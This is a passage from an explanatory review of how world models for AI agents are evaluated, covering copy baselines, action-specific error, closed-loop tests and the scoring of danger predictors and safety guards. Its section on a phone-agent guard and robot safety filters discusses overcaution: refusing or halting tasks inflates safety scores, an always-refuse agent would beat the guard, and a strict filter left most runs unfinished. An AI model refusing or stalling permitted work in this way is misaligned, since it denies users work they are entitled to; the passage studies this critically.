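| LGWM | 0.618 | 0.562 |
| Skill | 0.50 | 0.20 |

LGWM beats copying the current state at both one and ten steps. Copying should score lower at the longer horizon, but here it scores higher. The two tests probably use different screens or average the patches differently, so the fall in skill from 0.50 to 0.20 may not be due to the horizon alone.

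Most evaluations of screen prediction don't report a score for copying the current screen. *MobileDreamer* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) predicts the next phone screen as a list of elements, each with its type, text and position. Its model has an F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.43 for the same language model without the paper's training method and 0.38 for GPT-4.1. If an action replaced four of a screen's 20 elements, a copy would match the other 16 and score 0.80, more than MobileDreamer's average. If the action opened a new page and replaced 17 of them, the copy would score 0.15. Without knowing how often each kind of change happens, we can't tell how much of the 0.76 comes from predicting changes.

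Similarity scores have the same weakness. Fu and colleagues had models predict real phone sessions step by step. They scored how similar each predicted screen looked to the true one and whether a judge could tell from the predicted change which action had caused it. Working from the current screen alone, the image generator Flux.2-dev scored 69.9 out of 100 on one similarity measure, close to the 71.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, which writes screens as code. But Flux.2-dev scored 4.1 on whether the judge could recognise the action, while Claude scored 78.3. A model that nearly copied the current screen would get scores like Flux.2-dev's, but a model that made irrelevant changes could too.

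A fairer evaluation scores change and stability separately. In *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026), a judge model checks whether the action took effect and whether the rest of the screen, such as the status bar, stayed the same. A model that copies the current screen always passes the second check but fails the first whenever the action should have had an effect.

Comparing a model with a weak baseline can make it look better than it is. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) introduced OneLife, which learns the rules of a survival game as short programs. They counted the edits needed to turn each predicted state into the true one.

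| Model | Edits needed | True state ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random world model | 121.5 | 8.5 |
| WorldCoder | 27.2 | 0.0 |
| PoE-World | 10.6 | 10.8 |
| OneLife, without fitted weights | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| OneLife | 8.8 | 18.7 |

OneLife has a skill of 0.93 against the random model when error is measured in edits. But Khan and colleagues point out that the random model does badly mainly because it changes things that should stay the same. A state has roughly 150 entries, and a copy of the current state would need one edit for each entry that had changed. Khan and colleagues don't report how many entries change in a typical step, but if it is fewer than about nine, copying beats OneLife.

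The last column is stronger evidence that OneLife learned something, because predicting no change isn't enough to identify the right answer. The model has to pick the true next state from a set that also contains 6 to 10 altered versions of it, each of which breaks a game rule. OneLife still ranked the true state first less than a fifth of the time. A simple rule, such as choosing the candidate closest to the current state, would be a useful addition to the table.

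### A trivial reference for text replies

Copying can be too weak a baseline when the target is a message instead of a state. Games and command lines mostly report events, as the sample replies in *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) show. If a game has just printed "You take the block of cheese from the workbench" and the player then slices an apple, the old message is a poor prediction of the new one. Repeating the last message may therefore score close to zero on exact match, so beating it shows very little about a model.

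Always predicting the most common reply is often a better baseline. In many text games, that reply is some version of "nothing happens", the response to an action that fails. This baseline is the text equivalent of a climatology forecast, and its score is the share of actions in the test data that fail. It will score high if the data comes from an agent that tries things at random, since such an agent fails often, and low if the agent chooses from a list of valid actions.

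A third option is to predict an unchanged state, which can give a different answer from "nothing happens". Asking for an inventory produces a new message but changes nothing in the game. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) notes that deleting a file changes the state but may produce no informative reply. The baseline should therefore copy the state if the model predicts states, and use the most common reply if it predicts messages.

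In Gao and colleagues' version of ScienceWorld, each observation includes the room, the inventory and the current score along with the game's response. A copy of the previous observation would rarely match the next one exactly, but it could share most of its words. It would then score high on overlap measures and close to zero on exact match. *MemWM* (2026) makes the related criticism that overlap measures can miss errors in the few facts that matter to the agent, and it scores those facts separately.

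Two stronger baselines are also easy to build. One turns the command into a sentence, so that "drop purple potato" becomes "You drop the purple potato on the ground". This gets many routine replies right without any knowledge of the game's state, so it should fail mainly when an action is impossible or has side effects. The other looks up the most similar step in the training data and returns what happened next. When Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of lookup on screens, it picked the right next screen from about 100 candidates 44.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for LGWM.

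No reference or model can predict an outcome if the input omits the information that determines it. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) tests pairs of histories that end on the same screen. In one pair, the user copies different text in each history, then opens the same blank editor. Pasting then gives different results, so a model that sees only the current screen can't get both right.

### Do the predictions help agents?

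Knowing the next state helps agents in text games. In *Dyna-Mind* (2025), GPT-4o's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 51.3% to 64.8% when it received the true results of possible actions.

Gao and colleagues tested how much of this benefit remains when a world model predicts the results. Their agent proposed four actions at each step, and a critic network trained to estimate the chance of eventual success chose among the outcomes. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld.

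| How the agent chose | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Most frequently proposed action | 56.9 |
| Outcomes from an untrained world model | 61.7 |
| Outcomes from a trained world model | 66.4 |
| True outcomes | 70.4 |
| True outcomes, without newly revealed objects | 59.1 |

In the last row, Gao and colleagues removed newly revealed objects from the true outcomes, and most of the benefit disappeared. The agent therefore gains most from information about new objects, not from the observations that the world model predicts almost perfectly. The model's guesses about unseen objects are usually wrong in detail, but they still seem to help the critic choose.

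They then used the predictions to train an agent that acts without a world model after training. On ScienceWorld, its success rate was 52.9%, compared with 39.3% for standard reinforcement learning with a similar amount of real experience. The world model had to keep learning along with the agent to produce this improvement. In a single run where the world model stopped learning early, the success rate was 38.7%, no better than standard reinforcement learning.

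The evidence for phones and computers is weaker. Cao and colleagues report an average gain of 5.3% on Android tasks. In Wu and colleagues' web experiment, replacing a worse world model with a better one raised an agent's success rate from 12.1% to 14.3%, but this result doesn't include a comparison with an agent that had no world model.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, ran the missing comparison on 360 desktop tasks. One copy of a language model proposed three actions, and another copy chose one. The second copy saw no prediction, a predicted description of the future, or real screenshots of it, which the researchers obtained by trying each action and then resetting the computer. In some runs the agent also had a tutorial for the task. The table gives success rates for one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, with up to 50 steps per task.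 Where the researchers tested several horizons, the table gives the highest rate.

| What the judge saw | No tutorial (%) | With tutorial (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 47.4 | 57.4 |
| Predicted description | 49.4 | 54.0 |
| True future screenshots | 50.6 | 58.0 |

The tutorial added ten percentage points. Perfect foresight, in the form of true screenshots, added about three points without the tutorial and only 0.6 with it, well within the variation between runs. A more accurate world model could therefore have helped this agent only a little.

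Nguyen and colleagues examined the failures and found that the most common problem was the agent misjudging whether it had finished the task. The judge also often chose an action that had already failed. The judges had no special training and all came from one family of models, so a better judge might get more from the same screenshots, or it might need them less. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (2026) as evidence that predicted screens add little once an agent has a well-trained judge.

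## Does beating persistence show that a model knows what actions do?

No, because a model can beat persistence by predicting changes that happen whatever the agent does, such as a ball rolling onwards. It can still be wrong about how the results of two actions differ, and a planner chooses between actions by comparing their results.

### Several actions from one state

A recording contains only the outcome of the action the agent took. To test the alternatives, Rui Min and colleagues, in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, reset a simulator to the same state before each of several action sequences and compared each real endpoint with the model's prediction. This splits the model's error into a part that all the actions share and a part specific to each action.

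Suppose a ball is rolling and will move 10 cm forward whatever the agent does. The agent can nudge it 1 cm to the left or right. The table gives the ball's final position as centimetres forward and centimetres left of its starting point, (0, 0).

| | Nudge left | Nudge right | Mean squared error | Skill against copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Copying | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 101 | 0 |
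| Model A | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 | 0.99 |
| Model B | (10, −1) | (10, 1) | 4 | 0.96 |
| Model C | (6, 1) | (6, −1) | 16 | 0.84 |

All three models beat copying by a wide margin. If the goal is to get the ball to (10, 1), the agent should nudge left. Model A predicts the same position for both nudges, so the planner has no basis for choosing between them. Model B leads the planner to nudge right. Model C has the largest error but leads to the correct choice, because the position it predicts after a left nudge is at a squared distance of 16 from the goal, compared with 20 after a right nudge.

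To separate the two kinds of error, write z_j for the true endpoint of action j, p_j for the predicted one, and z̄ and p̄ for their averages over all the actions tested. The error for one action is e_j = p_j − z_j, and the average error is ē = p̄ − z̄. Each error is the average error plus a deviation from it, so

mean |e_j|² = |ē|² + mean |e_j − ē|² + 2ē · mean(e_j − ē).

The last term is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. This leaves

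mean squared error = |p̄ − z̄|² + mean |(p_j − p̄) − (z_j − z̄)|².

The first term is the shared error and the second is the action-specific error. Model C's error is entirely shared, while the errors of A and B are entirely action-specific.

A shared error can also mislead a planner if it is in the direction where the outcomes differ. If a model predicted both outcomes 4 cm too far left, at (10, 5) and (10, 3), the nudge to the right would appear to end closer to the goal. Model C's error is harmless only because it is in the forward direction, where the two nudges have the same effect.

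### Scoring the response to actions

The size of the action-specific error depends on how much the actions matter in the first place. Min and colleagues therefore divide it by the variation between the true outcomes:

Q = Σ |(p_j − p̄) − (z_j − z̄)|² / Σ |z_j − z̄|².

A model that predicts every difference between actions correctly has a Q of 0. An action-blind reference gives the same forecast for every action, so each p_j equals p̄, the numerator becomes Σ |z_j − z̄|², and Q is exactly 1. This holds for copying, for the long-run average, and even for a perfect forecast of the average outcome, so 1 − Q measures skill against any action-blind reference. In the example, Model A has a Q of 1, Model B has 4 and Model C has 0.

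Q also separates the size of the predicted differences from their direction. Let g be the overall size of the predicted differences divided by that of the true ones, and let c be the cosine similarity between the two sets. Expanding the square gives Q = 1 + g² − 2gc, or

1 − Q = c² − (g − c)².

This is Murphy's formula for skill without the bias term. If the predicted differences are the right size, g is 1 and the formula becomes 1 − Q = 2c − 1, so the model does better than an action-blind forecast only if c is above 0.5.

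The table gives results for TwoRoom, where an agent moves around two connected rooms. Min and colleagues tried four action sequences from each of 64 starting states and predicted 25 simulator steps ahead. PLDM and DreamerV3 learn their own latents, while PreJEPA and DINO-WM add a predictor to the frozen DINOv2 encoder.

| Model | Size, g | Direction, c | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 1.005 | 0.967 | 0.067 |
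| DreamerV3 | 0.987 | 0.873 | 0.252 |
| PreJEPA | 1.007 | 0.432 | 1.145 |
| DINO-WM | 1.048 | 0.288 | 1.495 |

PreJEPA and DINO-WM predict differences of about the right size, but largely in the wrong direction. Replacing each model's four predictions with their average would have lowered its error. The predictions still contain some information about actions, since shrinking the predicted differences until g equals c would lower Q to 0.81 for PreJEPA and 0.92 for DINO-WM.

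These two scores may make the models look worse than they are. Both models expect several past frames, which the test data lacked, so Min and colleagues filled the gaps with zeros. But DreamerV3 had its full history, and its Q in PushT still rose from 0.84 after one model step to 1.34 after five. So a model's response to actions can be useful one step ahead but misleading over the horizon a planner uses.

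A model can lower its squared error by shrinking the differences when their direction is uncertain, just as a weather model can by blurring its maps. In PushT, further training on squared error reduced g from 0.71 to 0.25 at 20 model steps, without clearly improving the direction of the differences. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), PreJEPA shrank the effects of actions towards zero, while LeWM exaggerated them and got their direction wrong. How badly LeWM distorted them depended on the task and the training run.

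### Which error affects the planner's choices?

Min and colleagues then asked which part of the error does more harm. They tested the same four models on four tasks: PushT, TwoRoom, Reacher (a jointed arm) and Cube (a robot arm that moves a block). For each task, they ran 300 action sequences from each of 256 new starting states in the simulator.

Using the true outcomes, they corrected either the average or the differences in the predictions and left the other unchanged. They then ranked the sequences by predicted distance from the goal, and checked the ranking and the top 30 against the real distances.

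The shared error was larger than the action-specific error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting the action-specific error improved both the ranking and the top 30 more than correcting the shared error did. For PreJEPA on Reacher, the rank correlation with the real distances was 0.29 higher. The other ten of the 16 combinations were unresolved on at least one comparison. Correcting the shared error did not clearly do better on either measure in any combination.

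A developer who wants to lower the mean squared error would naturally start with the larger part, and training also seems to reduce that part more. Between the first and tenth passes over the training data, LeWM's shared error fell by 88% in PushT and 75% in TwoRoom, while Q fell by 22% and 30%.

The action-specific repair had an advantage, though, because it uses 300 true differences per state, while the shared-error repair uses a single true average. The comparison therefore doesn't show which repair would be easier to learn. In a separate study of LeWM, where the agent carried out the mean of the best-ranked sequences, repairing the shared error worked better on PushT and Reacher.

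The 14 out of 16 figure also depends on which action sequences were used. The 300 sequences came from the last round of a planner's search, so they may have been too similar for their differences to add much error. With the four sequences per state used for Q, the action-specific part of the error was the larger one in 15 of 16 combinations.

Some failures come from the latent distance the planner uses, not from the predictor. When Min and colleagues replaced LeWM's predictions with the latents of the real endpoints, the rank correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.63 in PushT and from 0.46 to 0.98 in Reacher, but only from 0.02 to 0.03 in Cube. Latent distance in Cube is almost unrelated to the block's distance from its goal, so even a perfect predictor would not help this planner.

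### Why models neglect actions

Recordings rarely include two different actions taken from the same state, and the training loss measures the error only for the recorded action. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) calls the result visual inertia, in which a model relies on regularities in its recordings even though it receives the action as input.

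A model can often infer the next action from past frames. If a robot arm has been moving left throughout a demonstration, it will probably keep moving left, so the model can forecast its position without using the action. This forecast beats copying the last frame, but it fails when a planner needs to know what would happen if the arm moved right.

*Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) compares matched models trained with and without actions. Across four pairs of training runs, neither kind consistently had the lower error ten steps ahead. Replacing the recorded actions made little difference to the error, even at moments when the agent's command changed.

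Restarting the simulator gave cases where a different action would have visibly changed the image. Even in those cases, the predictor's output changed only slightly when the action changed. Moving the encoded state as far as the action should have moved it changed the output much more, so the predictor could respond to a shift of that size but made little use of the action.

One solution is to train the model on what other actions would have done. In *UWM-JEPA*, Radha and Goktas (2026) used a predictor with separate terms for the system's own motion and for the effect of the action. After ordinary training on recorded futures, the action term was about 3% as large as the motion term. When they restarted the simulator with newly sampled actions and trained on those outcomes, the two terms were about equal. *Do-JEPA* (2026) also trains on physical interventions. In a version of LeWM, its error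 in predicting the effects of actions was 28.4% lower than that of a control trained on the same data, so the improvement came from the training objective, not from extra examples.

A model that responds to actions may still respond poorly to unfamiliar ones. *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) tests three driving models by replacing a car's recorded path with other paths. For ReCast, the most accurate of the three, a measure of geometric consistency fell from 64.7 on paths typical of the training data to 46.3 on paths outside it. This matters for planning because a search can easily propose actions that no driver in the recordings took.

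### Masking and shuffling actions

A simpler test, which needs only recordings, is to give the model the wrong actions and check whether its predictions get worse. Min and colleagues ran this test on LeWM and the four models above, either replacing each action with the average action or shuffling the actions between test cases. On every task, using the average action raised the one-step error by at least 20%, and shuffling raised it by at least 34%.

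DINO-WM's error in TwoRoom became about 17 times as large with the average action as input and 25 times as large with shuffled actions. Q was 1.495 for the same model and task. The different horizons may explain part of the contrast, but the tests also measure different things. Shuffling can show that the model uses its action input, but not whether it would correctly predict the outcomes of other actions, because the recordings don't contain those outcomes.

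Radha and Goktas used similar controls on a task with a hidden variable. The model had to predict whether an object's velocity would be positive five steps later. A model that always gave the more common answer would be right 53% of the time.

| Actions given to the model | UWM-JEPA (%) | Comparison model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77.0 | 53.0 |
| None | 73.3 | 53.0 |
| Shuffled | 68.5 | 53.0 |
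| Wrong | 63.9 | 53.0 |

The comparison model, a recurrent network of the same size, gave the more common answer in every case, whatever the actions were. UWM-JEPA did respond to the actions. It beat the constant answer by 24 points with them and by 20 points without them, so the action input added about four points. The score without actions is therefore a better reference than the constant answer for judging what the action input adds.

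### Planning with an untrained predictor

If a world model helps an agent succeed, replacing its predictor with a random one should make the agent fail. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) ran this control on a simulated robot arm. They trained the same small predictor on top of several frozen video encoders, then repeated some of the tests with random predictor weights, keeping the encoder, planner and goal images the same.

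| Encoder | Task | Images | Successes, trained | Successes, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Close a door | Simulated snow | 28 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Close a door | Clean | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Open a drawer | Clean | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Close a door | Clean | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Open a drawer | Clean | 14 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

With V-JEPA 2 and clean images, the arm closed the door almost as often with the untrained predictor as with the trained one, so the trained predictor's 28 successes aren't evidence that it had learned anything. Alrasheed and colleagues attribute this to the task, which the planner can solve greedily by moving towards whatever looks most like the next goal image. The task can't be the only reason, because the untrained predictor failed to close the door with VideoMAEv2 on equally clean images.

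With V-JEPA 2.1 and snow, all 28 successes depended on the trained predictor. The V-JEPA 2 test used a different encoder and different images, so we can't tell which of these changed the result.

An untrained network differs from copying as a baseline. Its forecasts are mostly wrong, but they change with the action, so a planner can still use them to rank plans. Copying would forecast the same outcome for every plan, so the planner would have to choose arbitrarily. Random actions never completed any of these tasks, so a planner using copying would probably have scored zero even on the door task.

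### Models that predict change

Some latent world models predict only the change and add it to the current latent, as the motion network described earlier does with poses. *DeltaWorld* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to video of robot arms. It also gives more weight to errors near the robot's hand and the object being handled. It finds that region by removing both from the image and checking which parts of the latent change.

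On recordings from three kinds of robot, DeltaWorld's LPIPS was 31.1% lower than that of IWS, the best competing model. Its Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real videos, was 46.6% lower. Averaged over these recordings and an existing benchmark, DeltaWorld had an FVD of 191.5 and IWS about 237. A version of DeltaWorld that predicted the whole next latent instead of the change had an FVD of 228.0, losing most of that advantage. Hou and colleagues measured only how closely the generated videos matched recordings. They didn't include a copy baseline or use the model to control a robot, so we can't tell from their results how well it would distinguish between actions.

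A model may be able to predict the change without using the action. *AD-WM* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds extra networks during training that try to recover the action from the current latent and the predicted next one, which rewards predictions that depend on the action. The method discards these networks after training, and the planner works as before.

The table shows results for moving a cube with a simulated robot arm, starting from positions where the gripper isn't touching the cube. The figures are averages over three training runs.

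| Model | One-step squared error (× 1,000) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 2.72 | 3.7 |
| Predicts change | 3.61 | 34.7 |
| Predicts change, one action-recovery loss | 4.20 | 54.7 |
| AD-WM, both action-recovery losses | 4.27 | 52.0 |

LeWM had the lowest prediction error but succeeded least often, so choosing a model by prediction error would have meant choosing the least successful one. However, each model learns its own latents, so the errors are on different scales, and the models might rank differently by skill relative to copying.

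Qiu and colleagues looked for an offline score that does track success. They used each model to pick 30 of 300 action sequences, then measured how much worse the best of those 30 was than the best of all 300. Across 15 trained models, those with a smaller shortfall tended to succeed more (a rank correlation of 0.86), while those that ranked all 300 sequences more accurately did not (−0.40). This result makes sense for a planner that keeps only the best few candidates and searches again around them, though the evidence comes from one task.

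AD-WM also did better than LeWM in Reacher and TwoRoom, but worse in PushT, where it scored 92% to LeWM's 94%. On a real robot arm, it completed 32 of 45 pick-and-place trials, compared with 19 of 45 for V-JEPA 2-AC, a model with the same encoder and planner. Qiu and colleagues tested these two models in separate blocks instead of in random order, and people supplied the intermediate goals.

An encoder trained to recover the action by regression can miss useful information. *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (Lee, Suh and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which an action has a direction and a number B, which is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The agent moves |B| steps in that direction, so the sign of B has no effect. If the latent records only the direction, the best guess for B is its average, 0. If the latent also records the distance, only the sign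 of B is unknown, but the best guess is still 0. The average squared error is 2.5 in both cases, so regression does not train the encoder to record how far the agent went.

Lee and colleagues instead train a network to identify the agent's actual action in a list that includes other plausible actions. With this training, knowing the distance helps because it rules out half the values of B. Mean success over five tasks and two planners was 60.8%, compared with 53.9% for regression and 51.5% for LeWM. It seems to matter that the alternatives were plausible in the same situation, since a similar method that took them from other moments in the recordings reached 55.3%.

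Shi and colleagues target visual inertia directly with a method called CoCo. According to Min and colleagues, CoCo requires a model's rollouts to be consistent with one another when the action is reversed, mirrored or set to zero.

### Closed-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, the agent acts on the model's predictions and the environment responds. *World-In-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for video generators. A policy proposes several plans, the generator produces a video of each, and a second policy chooses one. The agent acts on the chosen plan, observes the result and starts again. The table gives success rates when a vision-language model proposes the plans. "Adapted" generators had extra training on actions and their results.

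| Task | No world model (%) | Best unadapted generator (%) | Best adapted generator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a partly hidden object | 50.3 | 64.8 | 62.6 |
| Navigate to where a photo was taken | 35.4 | 43.1 | 46.5 |
| Manipulate objects with a robot arm | 44.5 | 44.5 | 46.5 |

The generators helped with recognition and navigation, but without adaptation they did not improve manipulation. The best adapted generator raised manipulation success by two percentage points, or four episodes out of 200. When a weaker policy proposed the robot's actions, the same generator raised success from 24.0% to 44.7%. The measured value of a world model therefore depends heavily on the agent that uses it.

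Success on the recognition task had little to do with how good the videos looked. It was more closely related to what Zhang and colleagues call controllability, measured as 1 − LPIPS between the predicted and real observations. This measures prediction accuracy, so the result supports testing predictions as well as agents. The result would be easier to interpret alongside the score of a copying baseline.

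Reka's *WorldModelGym* benchmark tests a world model without a planner. A policy that has already learned a task performs it twice. The first time, it receives real images and earns a return of R₁. The second time, its actions still take effect in the real environment, but it receives only the world model's predicted images, and it earns R₂. The score is R₂ / R₁, the share of its return that the policy keeps. At fixed intervals, the model receives real observations to correct its predictions, because no model could predict a random environment indefinitely.

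The benchmark covers 125 tasks, including Atari games and robot manipulation. Because the policy is fixed in advance, it can't learn to avoid situations where the model is wrong. It also takes few of the unusual actions that a planner would consider, so a high score is weaker evidence about the model's predictions for those actions. A copying model would be a useful entry in the results. It would show the policy a frozen image until the next correction, and it could keep much of the return in any task where repeating one action works well enough.

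### Is task success the only score that matters?

Zhang and colleagues argue that we should judge world models by closed-loop success. AD-WM is a good example of why. It had the highest prediction error in its comparison but moved the cube 14 times as often as LeWM, so it is the better choice for that task.

Success at a task can have causes other than an accurate model. Reka objects that success rates mix the model's accuracy with the planner's ability to exploit the model's errors. The rule for choosing a plan matters too. In World-In-World, one generator's navigation success rose from 43.1% to 47.9% when a simple rule, "pick the one closest to the goal image", replaced the vision-language model that chose between videos. The untrained predictor that closed a door 27 times out of 30 is a more extreme case.

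Separate tests can also show which part of a model is at fault. In the clean-image tests by Alrasheed and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 98% of trials with V-JEPA 2.1 and 35% with VideoMAEv2. The encoder was the weaker part of the VideoMAEv2 model. When the researchers decoded an object's position five steps ahead, the predictor added only 6.5 mm of error to what the encoder alone would give with VideoMAEv2, compared with 10.5 mm with V-JEPA 2.1.

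However, nobody has shown that lowering Q reliably makes agents more successful. Min and colleagues trained 72 versions of LeWM's predictor with different objectives. One version lowered Q on Reacher by 8.4%, but the success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5. The reduction in Q may have been too small to matter, or the 256 test episodes too few to detect its effect.

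Task success is the right final test for a model built for planning, provided you also run the same agent with an untrained predictor or none at all. Q can then help explain a failure. Q requires restarting from an identical state, which is easy in a simulator and close to impossible on a street. For real recordings, the nearest substitutes are shuffling the actions and training a second predictor without them. The second predictor is a harder baseline to beat than copying because it can learn everything about the scene's motion except what the agent is about to do.

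## How should predictors of danger be scored?

A danger predictor should be scored mainly on how many hazards it predicts before they begin, how many false alarms it raises, and whether its warnings leave enough time to act. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. Hazards are rare and usually last several steps, so a forecast that nothing will change is nearly always right.

### A guard for phone agents

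An agent that controls a phone can spend money or delete data with a single tap. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a guard that checks each action before the agent takes it. The guard first rejects openly harmful instructions. A world model then describes in words the screen that each proposed action would produce and labels the action safe or unsafe, and an unsafe label ends the task.

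Yu and colleagues tested the guard on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. Their main safety–utility score is

0.8 × (share of high-risk tasks refused) + 0.2 × (share of low-risk tasks completed).

The guard raised this score from 0.191 to 0.596 for an agent built on the language model Qwen3-VL. An agent that refused every task would score 0.8, while the best system in the comparison scored 0.773. Yu and colleagues compared the guard with an unguarded agent and a safety prompt, but not with an agent that refuses every task.

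They also report the score with other weights, so we can work out the two shares separately. The guard raised refusals of high-risk tasks from about 13% to 66% and lowered completion of low-risk tasks from 42% to 34%. The two shares show this large gain in safety and moderate loss of usefulness more clearly than the combined score does.

A second test used 204 recorded phone sessions, half of them unsafe. The world model's F1 for detecting unsafe sessions was 0.723. Calling every session unsafe would give an F1 of 0.667, and four of the five rival methods scored no higher than that.

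### A safety filter for robots

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that overrides a robot's action when a world model predicts that failure will become unavoidable. They first trained a classifier to recognise failures, such as spilled sweets, from the latent. Its output ℓ(z) is negative when the latent z shows a failure. They then trained a second network to estimate

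V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted next latent after action a. V is negative if a failure has already happened or if every available action eventually leads to one. The filter calculates V for the predicted next latent and takes over if it falls below a small positive margin.

On a simulated car, for which the exact answer is known, the filter had an F1 of 0.984. This F1 measures how well it identifies safe states, which made up 78% of the total, so calling every state safe would score 0.88. With F1 calculated for unsafe states, the filter scores 0.95 and "always safe" scores 0. The filter is therefore good at recognising danger, and the 0.95 is better evidence of this than the 0.984. Nakamura and colleagues compared the filter with a version that was given the car's true state, but not with a predictor that always gives the same answer.

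They also had a simulated arm lift a block from between two others. The arm knocked over a neighbouring block in 36% of 50 runs without the filter and in 20% with it. A rival filter on a strict setting had a similar rate, 22%, but left 70% of the runs unfinished. Safety results need to include the share of unfinished runs, because a robot can avoid knocking anything over by not moving.

Any error in the world model carries over into V. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that accounts for this by becoming more cautious when its recent predictions have been wrong.

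### Surprise as an alarm

A world model can also raise an alarm when events differ from its predictions. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a model on normal runs of a two-armed robot that plugs in data-centre cables. They flagged a run as a failure if the model's prediction error or its uncertainty estimate rose above a threshold set using other normal runs.

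An alarm based on prediction error classified 87.9% of test runs correctly, and one based on uncertainty classified 92.0%. Ward and colleagues also report an alarm based on random scores, which was right 38.7% of the time. But nine of the 16 test runs were failures, so calling every run a failure would be right 56% of the time. Another useful reference would be an alarm based on how much the latent changes from one step to the next, which is the error of predicting no change. If that alarm worked as well, the world model would be unnecessary.

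Surprise also differs from danger. *CENTRY* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring AI risk, notes that an unexpected event may be harmless and a harmful one unsurprising. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested whether prediction error even identifies physically impossible events. They made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, and in each case the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling.

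V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, both over the gap, where stopping is impossible, and on the platform, where it is normal. The error depended on how the ball moved, not on whether the motion was possible. With a single error threshold, the model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. It wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos as impossible.

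In another test, Hristov and colleagues replaced short clips with a single repeated frame. The model's average error went up, even though copying the previous frame would predict a frozen clip perfectly. Prediction error can therefore be high even when nothing in the clip changes.

### When a clock predicts failure

Researchers often score a robot's failure monitor by whether it raised an alarm at any point in a run. Successful runs usually stop when the robot finishes, while failed runs continue until time runs out. An alarm that goes off after a fixed number of steps can therefore catch most failures without using any information about the robot.

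*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared such a clock with FIPER, a published monitor. The clock's balanced accuracy matched or beat FIPER's on four of five tasks. In PushT, the clock scored 97.1% and FIPER 71.2%. In a separate test with 816 new runs, letting successful runs stop early, with nothing else changed, raised the clock's score from 50.0% to 96.5%.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in simulated tasks where every failure was a timeout, so run length alone separated failures from successes perfectly.

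Li and colleagues recommend comparing only runs that are still going at the same step, so that a predictor using only elapsed time can score no better than 50%. FIPER scored 53.3% on PushT a quarter of the way through the time limit, so it gave little early information about which runs would fail. It scored higher on some other tasks, including 66.9% on one.

### A constructed example

In an invented example, an agent takes 10,000 steps and meets 20 hazards, each lasting 10 steps. Before every step, a predictor forecasts whether that step will be hazardous. Precision is the share of its hazard forecasts that are correct, and recall is the share of hazardous steps that it correctly forecasts.

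| Forecast | Correct (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Onsets foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 98.0 | none forecast | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| Same as now | 99.6 | 90 | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Learned predictor | 99.2 | 73 | 96 | 12 of 20 |

The persistence forecast, "same as now", misses the first step of each hazard and gives a false alarm just after each one ends, for a total of 40 errors. Its accuracy, precision and recall all look excellent, but it only reports hazards that have already begun, so a safety system could reach 99.6% accuracy without predicting the start of any hazard.

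The learned model predicts 12 onsets and tracks every hazard until it ends, but it misses eight onsets and raises 72 false alarms. These 80 errors are twice as many as the persistence baseline makes, so the model's skill against that baseline is 1 − 80/40 = −1. Rejecting every model with negative skill would rule out the only one of the three that gives any warning.

### Scoring onsets

The simplest remedy is to score only the forecasts made while the agent is safe. The example has 9,800 of these, and 20 come just before an onset. Suppose all 72 false alarms are among these forecasts. The learned predictor then has 12 hits, 8 misses and 72 false alarms, while copying has no hits and no false alarms, the same as "always safe".

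False alarms are commonly expressed as a share of all alarms or as a share of all quiet steps, and the two rates can give very different impressions. Of the predictor's 84 alarms, 72 (86%) were false, but those false alarms fell on only 0.7% of the 9,780 quiet steps. Readers can calculate both rates if they have the raw counts.

We can apply Gilbert's equitable threat score to these counts. Random alarms at the same rate would hit about 84 × 20 / 9,800 = 0.17 onsets, so the predictor scores

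(12 − 0.17) / (12 + 8 + 72 − 0.17) = 0.13,

and copying scores 0. Over all 10,000 steps, however, copying scores 0.81 and the learned predictor 0.70. Switching to a score designed for rare events doesn't help if most of the hits come from hazards that are already under way.

The equitable threat score also shrinks towards zero as events become rarer. If there were ten times as many quiet steps and the predictor performed equally well on each kind of step, its score would fall from 0.13 to 0.016. In 2011 Christopher Ferro and David Stephenson proposed the extremal dependence index to avoid this:

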